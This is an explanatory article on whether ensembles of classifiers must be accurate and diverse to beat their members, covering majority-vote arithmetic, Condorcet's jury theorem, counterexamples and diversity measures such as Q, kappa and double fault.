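# Dietterich's condition that ensembles need accurate and diverse classifiers, and its tests on deep networks

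## What did Dietterich claim about accurate and diverse classifiers?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training examples, which are inputs labeled with the correct class. The classifier's error rate is the share of inputs it gets wrong. The rate that matters is the one on inputs not used in training, because many algorithms can fit their training examples perfectly and still do poorly on new ones.

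An ensemble is a set of trained models, called members, with a rule that combines their outputs into one prediction. The simplest rule is the majority vote, which outputs the class that the most members predict. With more than two classes this is strictly a plurality vote, since the winning class may have fewer than half the votes. Neural networks usually output a probability for every class, so another common rule is to average the members' probabilities for each class and pick the class with the highest average. The two rules can give different answers. If three networks classifying an image as "cat" or "dog" give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority vote picks "dog", but averaging picks "cat", with a probability of about 0.57.

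### The sentence and its two definitions

In *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (2000), Thomas Dietterich reviewed ways of building ensembles and asked why they often do better than a single classifier. Near the start, he wrote that having "accurate and diverse" members is a "necessary and sufficient condition" for an ensemble to be "more accurate than any of its individual members". This means that every ensemble with both properties beats each of its members, and that no ensemble does so without them.

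Dietterich calls a classifier accurate if it has "an error rate of better than random guessing" on new inputs. He calls two classifiers diverse if they "make different errors on new data points".

Both definitions are easy to meet. With two equally common classes, random guessing errs half the time, so a classifier that errs 49 percent of the time counts as accurate. With ten equally common classes, guessing errs 90 percent of the time, so a classifier that errs 85 percent of the time also counts. Two classifiers count as diverse whether their mistakes differ on one input in a million or they never err together. The definition of diversity also covers only a pair, leaving open whether every pair in a larger ensemble has to differ. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) quotes both definitions and accepts them as true, but asks for "a more formal treatment", which is roughly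 the starting point for later work on measuring diversity.

### From three classifiers to twenty-one

Dietterich's argument starts with an ensemble of three classifiers. If they are identical, then whenever one is wrong on an input, the other two are wrong as well, and the vote repeats the mistake. The ensemble has the same error rate as a single classifier but needs three times the computation.

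Now suppose the three classifiers' errors are uncorrelated, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. When one is wrong, the other two may well be right and outvote it. If each errs on 30 percent of inputs, independently of the others, the vote fails when all three err, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or when exactly two err, which has probability 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189. The vote's error rate is therefore 0.216, compared with 0.3 for each classifier alone.

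The general case has L members, each with error rate p, and all erring independently. The number of members that are wrong on a given input then follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in L tosses of a biased coin. The vote fails when more than half the members are wrong:

P(vote wrong) = Σ C(L, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over every whole number k greater than L/2

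Here C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the L members are wrong. Dietterich works out the sum for 21 members that each have an error rate of 0.3. It runs from k = 11 to k = 21 and gives the majority vote an error rate of 0.026. The vote's error rate is this low because an average of 6.3 members are wrong on an input, and 11 or more are rarely wrong at once.

By the same formula, voting increases the error rate when p is above one half. By symmetry, a vote of 21 independent members with an error rate of 0.7 is wrong with probability 0.974. This is why the condition requires accuracy as well as diversity. Dietterich advises building classifiers with error rates below 0.5 whose errors are "at least somewhat uncorrelated".

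That advice does not quite match the two definitions. The threshold of one half equals random guessing only when there are two equally common classes. With more classes, the wrong votes can be split among several answers, so the right class can win with less than half the votes, and the formula gives only an upper limit on the vote's error. The larger mismatch concerns diversity. The figure of 0.026 depends on the members' errors being fully independent, meaning that knowing some members are wrong, however many, gives no information about the others. This is a much stronger condition than making different errors. The calculation proves a result for an ideal case, and Dietterich uses it to make the general claim plausible.

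In practice, increasing diversity can also reduce accuracy. Training each member on a different subset of the input features, for example, can make the members differ. Dietterich reports that Tumer and Ghosh tried this in 1996 on sonar data with 25 features, and that removing even a few features hurt the individual classifiers so much that the vote did not perform well either.

### Hansen, Salamon and Condorcet

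Dietterich credits the condition to Hansen and Salamon's *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990), which showed that an ensemble of similar networks can reduce the classification error that remains after tuning a single network's architecture and parameters. David Opitz and Richard Maclin state the theorem behind this in *Popular Ensemble Methods* (1999). If the networks' average error rate on an input is below 50 percent, and they err independently, the ensemble's expected error on that input falls to zero as the number of networks goes to infinity. Opitz and Maclin add that such assumptions "rarely hold in practice".

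Dietterich's shorter sentence omits two features of the theorem. First, the theorem describes a limit as the ensemble grows, so it does not establish how an ensemble of three or five compares with its best member. Second, its accuracy condition applies to each input, which is much stricter than requiring a low overall error rate. Suppose networks err independently on each input, with probability 0.15 on four fifths of inputs and 0.9 on the remaining fifth. Their overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.30, the same as in Dietterich's example. A vote of 21 such networks gets practically all the easy inputs right and practically all the hard ones wrong. Its error rate is therefore about 0.20, nearly eight times the 0.026 that the binomial formula gives for p = 0.3, and adding more networks does not help.

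The mathematics is two centuries older than Hansen and Salamon's paper. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Jury Theorems* gives the result in modern terms. A group chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches one.

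Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. The new voters can change the result only if it was decided by one vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and they overturn a right majority if both are wrong. A group that is wrong by one vote has one more wrong voter, and one fewer right voter, than a group that is right by one vote. If p is again the chance that one voter errs, the ratio of the chance of correcting a wrong majority to the chance of overturning a right one is therefore p(1 − p)² to p²(1 − p), which simplifies to (1 − p) to p. Correction is more likely exactly when p is below one half, and for p = 0.3 the ratio is seven to three. When p is below one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches one by the law of large numbers, because the share of right votes in a very large group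 settles at 1 − p, which is more than half.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. *Jury Theorems* explains why voters who never talk to each other still don't vote independently. They see the same evidence, share concepts and methods, and work under the same conditions, so their errors are correlated. For example, one misleading witness can fool the whole jury. Members of an ensemble don't communicate while voting either, but they usually learn from the same or overlapping training examples, often with the same algorithm, so their errors can be correlated too.

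One could instead require independence only after fixing the common causes, such as the evidence in the case at hand. But then each voter must be right more often than wrong under every possible set of common causes, including misleading ones, which is hard to believe. The entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. The networks above show the same tension. They err independently once the input is fixed, but on a fifth of the inputs, most of them fail, which is worse than a coin toss.

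### Three reasons why ensembles can help

Although independent errors are hard to achieve, Dietterich argues that good ensembles are often possible in practice, for three reasons. All three treat a learning algorithm as a search through a space of hypotheses, where each hypothesis is one candidate classifier.

The statistical reason is a shortage of data. When there are too few training examples for the number of possible hypotheses, many hypotheses fit the examples equally well, and the algorithm has no grounds for preferring one. Some of them will do badly on new inputs, so voting among them lowers the risk of choosing a bad one.

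The computational reason holds even when data are plentiful. Many algorithms improve a hypothesis by small local steps and can get stuck where no small step helps, even though better hypotheses exist. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the training error, and decision trees grow greedily, one question at a time. Finding the best network or tree is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Searches from different starting points get stuck in different places, and combining the hypotheses they reach may come closer to the true function than any one of them.

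The representational reason applies when no hypothesis in the space matches the true function. In an example from the 2009 Scholarpedia article *Ensemble learning*, classifiers that can draw only circular boundaries between two classes cannot trace an irregular boundary, but a majority vote of enough of them can. Dietterich argues that this reason also applies to neural networks, even though a large enough network can represent almost any function, because training on a finite sample explores only some of those functions and stops when it finds one that fits. A combination of trained networks may therefore lie outside the space that the algorithm effectively searches.

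These reasons explain why an ensemble can beat a single training run, but they give less cause to expect it to beat the best of many runs. Dietterich's decision-tree experiment has the same limit. Dietterich altered C4.5, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, so that it picked at random among the 20 best questions at each branch, and let 200 such trees vote. On nearly all the data sets, the vote had a lower error rate than a single run of ordinary C4.5. This result is useful for choosing a method, but the ordinary tree was not among the 200 voters, and the experiment did not compare the vote with the best of them.

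### The average member and the best member

An ensemble can be better than its average member or better than its best member. The gain over the average member is the members' mean error rate minus the ensemble's error rate, and the gain over the best member is the lowest member error rate minus the ensemble's. For example, if three members have error rates of 10, 30 and 35 percent and their errors are independent, their majority vote errs on about 15 percent of inputs. The members' mean error rate is 25 percent, so the ensemble's error rate is about 10 points lower than the mean but about 5 points higher than the best member's. Anyone able to identify the best member would do better to use it alone.

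An ensemble can be more accurate than its average member without being more accurate than its best. The two baselines are equal only when all members are equally accurate. Condorcet's theorem and the calculation with 21 classifiers both assume this, so the fall in error from 0.3 to 0.026 is an improvement over both baselines. Neither result covers the case where a strong classifier votes alongside weak ones.

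Most known guarantees compare an ensemble with its average member, which is easier to beat than its best member. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* recalls a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby for models that predict a number. If the ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error is never higher than the members' average squared error. According to *Ensemble learning*, a combination of classifiers is not guaranteed to beat its best member, and it has a guarantee relative to its average member only in special cases.

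By "more accurate than any of its individual members," Dietterich means more accurate than the best member, which can be much harder than beating the average member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) compared three-model votes of language models with their strongest member on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, and the vote was more accurate in only 404 of 4,060 ensembles.

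## Is the condition really necessary and sufficient?

"Necessary and sufficient" is two claims, and one counterexample is enough to refute either. The smallest counterexample to sufficiency is an ensemble of two members in which a coin toss settles disagreements. The ensemble is right on every input that both members classify correctly and, on average, on half of those that only one does. Its expected accuracy is therefore the mean of the two members' accuracies, which can't exceed that of the better member, however different their errors are. A majority vote needs at least three members to beat its best one, and even with three it may fail.

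### How the arrangement of errors decides the vote

Suppose three classifiers each get six of ten inputs right on a problem with two equally common classes, so all three count as accurate under Dietterich's definition. All of them are right on the same four inputs, and only one is right on each of the other six, with each classifier being the only correct one twice. Every pair of classifiers then differs on four inputs. But the majority vote is right only on the first four inputs, an accuracy of 0.4, because on each of the other six, two classifiers are wrong together and outvote the third.

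Now suppose exactly two members are right on each of nine inputs, with each pair right together on three of them, and all three are wrong on the tenth. Each member is still right on six inputs, but the vote is right on nine, an accuracy of 0.9. If the errors are independent, the vote's accuracy falls in between, at 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2000), in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way to arrange the right and wrong answers in this example. There are 28, ignoring differences in how the members are numbered. The vote is more accurate than the members in 12 arrangements, equally accurate in 11 and less accurate in 5. Five of the 11 ties include at least two identical members. In the other 23 arrangements, every member is accurate and every pair makes different errors, but the vote is more accurate than its members in only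 12. With 100 inputs there are 36,151 arrangements, and the vote is less accurate than its members in 31 percent. These figures are not probabilities because, as Kuncheva and colleagues point out, it is unknown which arrangements are likely in practice.

We can find the best and worst cases by counting right votes. Let p now be each member's accuracy instead of its error rate. Three members cast an average of 3p right votes per input, and the ensemble gets an input right when at least two members do. A third right vote on an input adds nothing, and neither does a lone right vote. In the best case, as few right votes as possible are surplus, and the ensemble's accuracy is the smaller of 3p/2 and 1.

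The worst arrangement wastes as many right votes as possible. Every input that the ensemble gets right has three right votes, and every input that it gets wrong has one. If V is the vote's accuracy, the number of right votes per input is 3V + (1 − V) = 1 + 2V. Setting this equal to 3p gives V = (3p − 1)/2, for any p of at least one third. The limits for three voters are therefore:

(3p − 1)/2 ≤ V ≤ 3p/2

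| Accuracy of each member | Worst vote | Vote with independent errors | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.648 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.784 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.896 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.972 | 1.00 |

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, derived upper and lower limits for ensembles of different sizes. They call the best arrangement of errors the "pattern of success" and the worst the "pattern of failure". In the pattern of success, an error by one member makes an error by any other member less likely, and this negative dependence is the same for every pair. Independent errors, usually treated as the ideal, are therefore not the best case.

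*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) shows by example how much an ensemble's accuracy can depend on where its members' errors fall. Seven classifiers, each with accuracy 0.6, vote on 100 inputs and cast 420 correct votes in total. If the classifiers are identical, all seven are right on the same 60 inputs and wrong on the other 40, so the ensemble's accuracy is also 0.6. If the correct votes are spread evenly, every input gets at least four, which is a majority, and the ensemble makes no errors.

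Larger ensembles can also do much worse than independence predicts. With an odd number L of members, the majority vote is wrong on an input only when at least (L + 1)/2 members are wrong, so its error rate is at most 2L/(L + 1) times the members' average error rate. For Dietterich's 21 classifiers, each with an error rate of 0.3, this limit is about 0.57, whereas independent errors would give 0.026. The multiplier approaches two as L grows. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives twice the average error rate as a general limit, which also covers weighted votes.

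Neither extreme is necessarily common. Ruta and Gabrys (2002) call negatively correlated classifiers "a very unlikely situation in real-world classification problems" in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*. Later work rules out the worst arrangements by assuming that an ensemble is "competent", a condition on how often large shares of its members err together.

### Why pairwise differences are not enough

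Requiring a certain amount of difference between each pair of members doesn't generally repair the condition. Suppose again that three members of accuracy 0.6 classify ten inputs. This time all three are right on two inputs, all three are wrong on two, and exactly two are right on the remaining six, with each pair right together on two of those six. Every pair disagrees on four inputs and errs together on two, as in the earlier arrangement, but the vote's accuracy is now 0.8 instead of 0.4.

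An identity in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* accounts for the gap. Let D be the double fault (the share of inputs that both members of a pair get wrong), averaged over the three pairs, and let F be the all-wrong rate (the share that all three get wrong). For a vote of three:

vote's error rate = 3D − 2F

The vote fails when two or three members are wrong. Adding up the three pairs' double faults counts an input once if two members are wrong and three times if all three are, so the formula subtracts two of those three counts. Both arrangements have D = 0.2, but the error rate is 0.6 in the one with F = 0 and 0.2 in the one with F = 0.2. With the double fault fixed, it is better for all three members to fail on the same inputs, because the third wrong vote does no further harm.

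Pairwise figures can still guarantee a gain if they are extreme enough. F can't be negative, so the vote must beat the best member whenever D is less than a third of that member's error rate. For members of accuracy 0.6, this guarantee requires a double fault below 0.133, whereas independent errors give 0.16.

### A strong member among weak ones

The earlier vote with error rates of 10, 30 and 35 percent already showed that even full independence isn't enough when one member is much better than the others. A more uneven example makes the reason clear. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6, and their errors are independent. The vote is right in three cases:

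- All three are right: 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.342.
- The strong member and exactly one weak member are right: 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.456.
- Only the two weak members are right: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018.

The vote's accuracy is therefore 0.816. This is about 10 points above the members' average of 0.717 and 13 points below the best member.

The two weak members correctly outvote the strong one on 1.8 percent of inputs, but wrongly outvote it on 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 15.2 percent. In general, adding two independent members of accuracy q to one of accuracy p improves accuracy only if (1 − p)q² is greater than p(1 − q)². If the first classifier is right 95 percent of the time, the two added members must each be right more than about 81 percent of the time.

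Dietterich's definition of an ensemble also allows weighted votes, but the claim still fails here when votes are weighted. When both weak members contradict the strong one, the strong one is still right about 89% of the time. If the two classes are equally common and each member is equally accurate on both, the best rule for combining the three predicted classes is to follow the strong member every time, which makes the ensemble only as accurate as its best member.

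Real ensembles also meet the condition without gaining from it. In the MMLU-Pro test of language models described earlier, every model answered at least 40 percent of the questions correctly, far better than guessing among up to ten options. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* also reports that in every three-model ensemble, another member correctly answered some question that the strongest got wrong. All the ensembles therefore had accurate members, at least some of which made different errors, but few ensembles beat their strongest member.

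### Ensembles that gain without accurate members

Accuracy, as Dietterich defines it, is not necessary either. Suppose three classifiers vote on ten inputs. All three are wrong on four inputs, and exactly two are right on each of the other six, with each pair right together on two. Each classifier is right on four inputs, which is worse than tossing a coin, but the majority vote is right on six.

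With two classes this example is artificial, because anyone who knew that a classifier was wrong 60 percent of the time could reverse its answers. A more natural case combines one poor classifier with two better ones. Let classifier A be wrong only on inputs 1 to 3, let B be wrong only on inputs 4 to 6, and let C be right only on inputs 1 to 4. A and B each have an accuracy of 0.7, and C has 0.4. The vote fails only on inputs 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 0.8. C is worse than random guessing, but the vote is more accurate than A or B because C is right on four of the six inputs where they disagree.

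### More than two classes

With more than two classes, members can beat random guessing, err independently and still form an ensemble that is almost always wrong. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and on every input each member independently picks the right class with probability 0.3, one particular wrong class with probability 0.4, and one of the other eight with probability 0.3. Each member is three times as accurate as guessing, but as the ensemble grows, that wrong class receives close to 40 percent of the votes and the right class close to 30 percent. With 101 members, the right class wins on only about one input in ten. With 1,001 members, it almost never wins. This could happen if most networks in an ensemble were more likely to label photographs of one breed of dog as another breed than as the right one.

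A large ensemble can also be almost always right when its members are usually wrong. If the members are right 30 percent of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, each wrong class gets under 8 percent of the votes, so the right class wins. The result of a large vote of independent members depends on whether the right class is the most likely single answer on the input. An accuracy above one half guarantees this, but an accuracy above random guessing guarantees it only when there are two classes.

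*New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) bounds the accuracy of a majority vote among independent voters for any number of classes. Under certain conditions, the vote's error rate falls exponentially toward zero as the number of voters grows. When those conditions fail, adding voters increases the error rate.

### What has to be independent?

Vardeman and Morris (2013), in *Majority Voting by Independent Classifiers Can Increase Error Rates*, criticize the common use of Condorcet's theorem to show that voting improves on any set of sufficiently good, uncorrelated classifiers. They give a two-class counterexample and argue that the claim is correct only if the classifiers' errors are independent, and that independent outputs or uncorrelated errors are not enough.

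Two small examples show the difference. In the first, three classifiers label 24 inputs, and each of the eight possible combinations of their outputs occurs three times, so the outputs are fully independent. Suppose the classifiers are right on all 6 inputs where they agree. On the 18 where they split two to one, suppose the majority is right on 6 and the minority classifier is right on 12, with each classifier in the minority equally often in both groups. Each classifier is then right on 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 inputs, or 58 percent, but the majority vote is right on only 12, or 50 percent.

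In the second example, the errors of any two classifiers are uncorrelated. Out of 100 inputs, all three classifiers are right on 28, exactly two are right on 24, and exactly one is right on 48, again with equal turns. Each has an accuracy of 0.6. Any two are right together on 28 + 8 = 36 inputs, which matches the 0.6 × 0.6 expected under independence. Yet the vote is right on only 52 inputs. Full independence would also require all three to be wrong together on about 6 inputs, which never happens here.

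Baker, Xu and colleagues (2014) replied that independent outputs are seldom of interest in medicine, because any reasonable test for a disease depends on whether the patient has it, so the outputs of different tests are related. They considered tests that are independent once the patient's disease status is known, as might happen if one test detects abnormal tissue and another detects a protein. Voting generally worked well in many examples with three equally good tests, but they found that this kind of independence does not guarantee an improvement.

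Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, explains how such a vote can fail. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cats and half show dogs, and each classifier is right on 90 percent of the cats but only 30 percent of the dogs, an accuracy of 0.6. Suppose also that the classifiers err independently within each class. A majority vote of three is right on 97.2 percent of the cats but only 21.6 percent of the dogs, so its accuracy falls slightly, to 0.594. With 21 voters the accuracy is about 0.51, because the ensemble labels nearly everything "cat".

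Zhu shows that, for two equally common classes, a vote among many classifiers can be more accurate than its average member only if the members' average accuracy is at least 50% on each class. The exception is a collection whose members are worse than guessing. The result also holds for correlated members, as long as the total correlation stays limited. It is consistent with Robert Schapire's 1990 proof that classifiers only slightly better than guessing can be turned into arbitrarily accurate ones. Schapire's method, boosting, builds the classifiers in sequence, and his proof does not imply that a simple majority vote over any collection of weak classifiers would become arbitrarily accurate.

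The cat and dog example also does not contradict the claim that Vardeman and Morris accept. The classifiers' errors are independent within each class but not overall. If one classifier errs, the photograph probably shows a dog, so the others are likely to err too. Any two of them err together on 25 percent of the photographs, compared with 16 percent if their errors were independent.

### What remains of the claim

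An ensemble can't beat its best member unless some members make different errors. This part of Dietterich's sentence holds without extra assumptions. Dietterich showed it for a majority vote with three identical classifiers. It is also true of averaged probabilities, because if every member ranks the same class first, that class also has the highest average.

When an ensemble averages probabilities, "different errors" must include different wrong answers to the same input. Suppose two networks each give the right class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6, but the wrong class is different for each network. Both networks are wrong, but the right class has the highest average, at 0.4 compared with 0.3 for each wrong class. A majority vote could not produce the right answer here, because neither network chose it.

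We can read the rest more charitably by adding the assumptions behind Dietterich's calculation, which are that members have equal error rates below one half and make independent errors. The binomial argument then proves that a vote of three or any larger odd number of members is more accurate than any single member, as long as the members make some errors. Under these assumptions, the condition is sufficient. With two classes, accuracy is also necessary, because independent members with equal error rates of one half or more gain nothing from voting.

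The charitable reading does not make diversity necessary in the same strong sense. The vote of the three classifiers that reached 0.9 beat the individual classifiers by more than independent errors would allow, because their errors were dependent. An ensemble can therefore gain without independent errors, although they guarantee a gain when the members are equally accurate and err less than half the time. The members do have to make different errors for the ensemble to gain, but this alone does not guarantee a gain.

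## How is diversity measured from the errors classifiers make?

Dietterich's definition of diversity is so easy to meet that it can't rank ensembles. Researchers have therefore proposed numerical measures, hoping to predict how much an ensemble will gain from voting and to choose its members. Most can be computed from just a record of which members were right on each input in a labeled set. Kuncheva and Whitaker collected ten of these measures, several of which are the same quantity on different scales.

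### Five measures for a pair

For two classifiers, every input belongs to one of four groups. The letters stand for the share of inputs in each group, so they add up to one.

| | Second classifier right | Second classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier right | a | b |
| First classifier wrong | c | d |

The disagreement is b + c, the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two members is right. The double fault is d, the share on which both are wrong. With more than two classes, recording only whether each answer is right or wrong loses some information. If two members give different wrong answers, the input counts toward the double fault and not toward the disagreement, even though their answers differ.

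Three other measures compare the table with what independent errors would produce:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

ρ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

The statistician Udny Yule published Q in 1900. The second measure, ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Kappa (κ) comes from research on how well human raters agree. It takes the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest value this difference could have. All three measures are zero for independent errors, positive if the classifiers tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones, so low values mean high diversity.

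Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80 of 100 inputs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 inputs, each alone is right on 16, and both are wrong on 4. The disagreement is 0.32, the double fault is 0.04, and Q, ρ and κ are all zero. If instead both are right on 72, each alone is right on 8, and both are wrong on 12, the disagreement halves to 0.16 and the double fault triples to 0.12. Both ρ and κ rise to 0.5, but Q rises to 0.86.

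Q is always at least as far from zero as ρ, and the gap can be very large when the classifiers are accurate. If two classifiers each make one error in 100 inputs, on different inputs, Q is −1, its lowest possible value, while ρ is only about −0.01. Independent classifiers with the same error rate would also rarely err on the same input, so there is little evidence of negative dependence.

For an ensemble of more than two members, the usual practice is to compute the measure for every pair and take the average.

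### How disagreement and double fault depend on accuracy

The first classifier's error rate is c + d and the second's is b + d. Averaging the two gives an identity:

1 − mean accuracy = double fault + ½ × disagreement

The same relation holds for the averages over all pairs in an ensemble. At a fixed mean accuracy, every two-point rise in disagreement lowers the double fault by exactly one point, so each measure can be calculated from the other.

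When accuracy varies, however, disagreement and double fault can rank ensembles in opposite orders. Two independent classifiers that are each 60 percent accurate have a disagreement of 0.48 and a double fault of 0.16. At 90 percent accuracy, these values fall to 0.18 and 0.01. The weaker pair is therefore more diverse by disagreement but less diverse by double fault. Both pairs err independently, so neither ranking measures dependence.

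The identity also means that disagreement can't exceed twice the mean error rate, since the double fault can't be negative. Two classifiers that are each 95 percent accurate can disagree on at most 10 percent of inputs. So when classifiers differ in accuracy, choosing those with high disagreement partly selects for inaccurate ones, and choosing those with low double fault partly selects for accurate ones. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* uses the same identity in its audit of diversity measures for language models.

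Kuncheva and Whitaker distinguish symmetric measures, which stay the same if every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong answer becomes right. Disagreement, Q, ρ and κ are symmetric, but the double fault is not. A symmetric measure can give the same value to an ensemble whose majority vote is always right and one whose vote is always wrong. For example, if two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, the vote is always right and the mean disagreement between pairs is two thirds. Reversing every answer makes the vote always wrong but leaves the mean disagreement at two thirds.

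### Measures for the whole group

The other five measures start from the number of members that are right on each input. For an ensemble of L members, they are:

- Kohavi-Wolpert variance multiplies the share of members that are right on an input by the share that are wrong, and averages the product over inputs.
- Entropy takes the size of the minority on each input, whether the minority is right or wrong, and divides it by the largest minority possible. The average over inputs runs from 0 to 1. Despite its name, this version contains no logarithm.
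- Difficulty is the variance, across inputs, of the share of members that are right. It is high when all members find the same inputs hard, so a low value means high diversity.
- Generalized diversity is one minus the ratio of two probabilities: that two randomly chosen members both fail on an input, and that one randomly chosen member fails.
- Coincident failure diversity uses only inputs on which at least one member fails. It is 1 if every failure is by a single member and 0 if all members always fail together.

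Many of these measures are closely related. If r of the L members are right on an input, r(L − r) of the L(L − 1)/2 pairs disagree on it. The Kohavi-Wolpert variance averages the same product, r(L − r), but divides it by L², so it equals the mean disagreement times (L − 1)/(2L). Similar algebra relates most of the other measures to mean disagreement. In the table below, p is the members' mean accuracy and m is their mean disagreement. The last column gives the values for three members with p = 0.8 and m = 0.32.

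| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Double fault | (1 − p) − m/2 | 0.040 |
| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | m(L − 1)/(2L) | 0.107 |
| Kappa for the group | 1 − m/[2p(1 − p)] | 0 |
| Difficulty | p(1 − p) − m(L − 1)/(2L) | 0.053 |
| Generalized diversity | m/[2(1 − p)] | 0.800 |

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006) derived an equivalent result for disagreement and these five measures in *An analysis of diversity measures*. For an ensemble of a given size, all six depend only on the mean accuracy and the sum, over inputs, of the squared number of wrong members. They therefore rank ensembles of the same size and mean accuracy in the same order of diversity. With three members, entropy also gives this order because it is 1.5 times the mean disagreement. This is because every input without a unanimous result has one member in the minority and two disagreeing pairs.

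### Two trios with the same pairwise table

Suppose two ensembles each have three members with 80 percent accuracy, tested on 100 inputs. In both ensembles, every pair of members has the counts expected from independent errors: both are right on 64 inputs, only the first on 16, only the second on 16, and neither on 4. The ensembles differ only in how the errors shared by one pair overlap with those shared by the other pairs.

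| Number of inputs with | Trio A | Trio B |
|---|---|---|
| No member wrong | 52 | 48 |
| One member wrong | 36 | 48 |
| Two members wrong | 12 | 0 |
| Three members wrong | 0 | 4 |
| Majority vote right | 88 | 96 |

In trio A, each pair of members is wrong together on a separate set of 4 inputs, so two wrong votes outvote a right one on 12 inputs. In trio B, all three members are wrong on the same 4 inputs, and the vote is right on all the others. With fully independent members, the vote would be 89.6 percent accurate, which is between the two trios.

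Nine of the ten measures have the same value for both trios. The exception is coincident failure diversity, which is 0.875 for trio A, where at least one member fails on 48 inputs, and 0.923 for trio B, where at least one member fails on 52. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, call disagreement "good" where the vote is right and "bad" where it is wrong. Disagreement is bad on a quarter of the inputs where trio A's members disagree, and on none of those where trio B's do.

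*Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) describes a cruder scheme, the four levels of diversity that Amanda Sharkey proposed for neural networks. At level 1, no two members are ever wrong on the same input. At level 2, some are, but the majority is always right. At level 3, the majority is sometimes wrong, but the members are never all wrong at once. At level 4, the members are all wrong on some inputs. This scheme ranks the trios in the wrong order, with trio A at level 3 and trio B at level 4, the worst, although B is more accurate. Brown and colleagues point out that a single input can decide the level.

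### What pairwise measures leave out

As shown earlier, a vote of three has an error rate of 3D − 2F, where D is the mean double fault and F is the all-wrong rate. Subtracting this from the best member's error rate gives the gain over the best member:

gain over the best = 1 − best accuracy − 3D + 2F

The gain is 0.20 − 0.12 + 0 = 0.08 for trio A and 0.20 − 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.16 for trio B. The first two terms come from the members' accuracies and the pairwise tables. The last term depends on how often all three members fail at once, which pairwise tables don't contain, so pairwise measures cannot determine the gain in general, even when combined.

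The pairwise tables do limit F, which can't be negative or greater than the double fault of any pair. For trios with this pairwise table, the gain must lie between 8 and 16 points, and A and B are the two extremes. When members' accuracies are uneven, these limits can be enough to show whether the vote beats the best member. In the earlier example of independent classifiers with accuracies of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean double fault D is about 0.067. Since F is at most D, the gain over the strong member is at most 1 − 0.95 − 0.067, which is below zero. With these pairwise tables, the vote would therefore lose to the strong member however the three sets of errors overlapped.

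Pairwise measures leave out more in larger ensembles. Mean accuracy determines the average number of wrong members per input and, together with the mean double fault, the average of that number squared. The vote's error rate is the share of inputs on which more than half of the L members are wrong, and this share can differ even when both averages are the same.

### Ten measures in four experiments

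An imperfect measure of diversity could still be useful if it usually tracked the majority vote's gain over the best member. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested this in four experiments using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two orderings match. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between diversity and this gain, because some measures fall as diversity rises.

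| Experiment | Weakest correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated votes, with about the same Q for every pair | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Every arrangement of votes at accuracy 0.6 | 0.51 (Q) | 0.74 (coincident failure diversity) |
| Trained classifiers on breast cancer data | 0.17 (Q) | 0.38 (coincident failure diversity) |

In the simulation, they generated right and wrong answers on 1,000 inputs for ensembles of three, five or nine members, with accuracies of about 0.6 or 0.7. They set a target value of Q between −1 and 1, applied it to every pair of members, and sampled the resulting ensembles to cover the range fairly evenly. All ten measures then tracked the gain closely. The vote was less accurate than the best member only in ensembles whose members were positively dependent but not identical.

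Those conditions favor the diversity measures because members were about equally accurate, all pairs were about equally dependent, and the ensembles covered a much wider range of diversity than ordinary training would produce. Kuncheva and Whitaker warn that with randomly generated votes, most values of Q would be near zero and the correlation might not appear.

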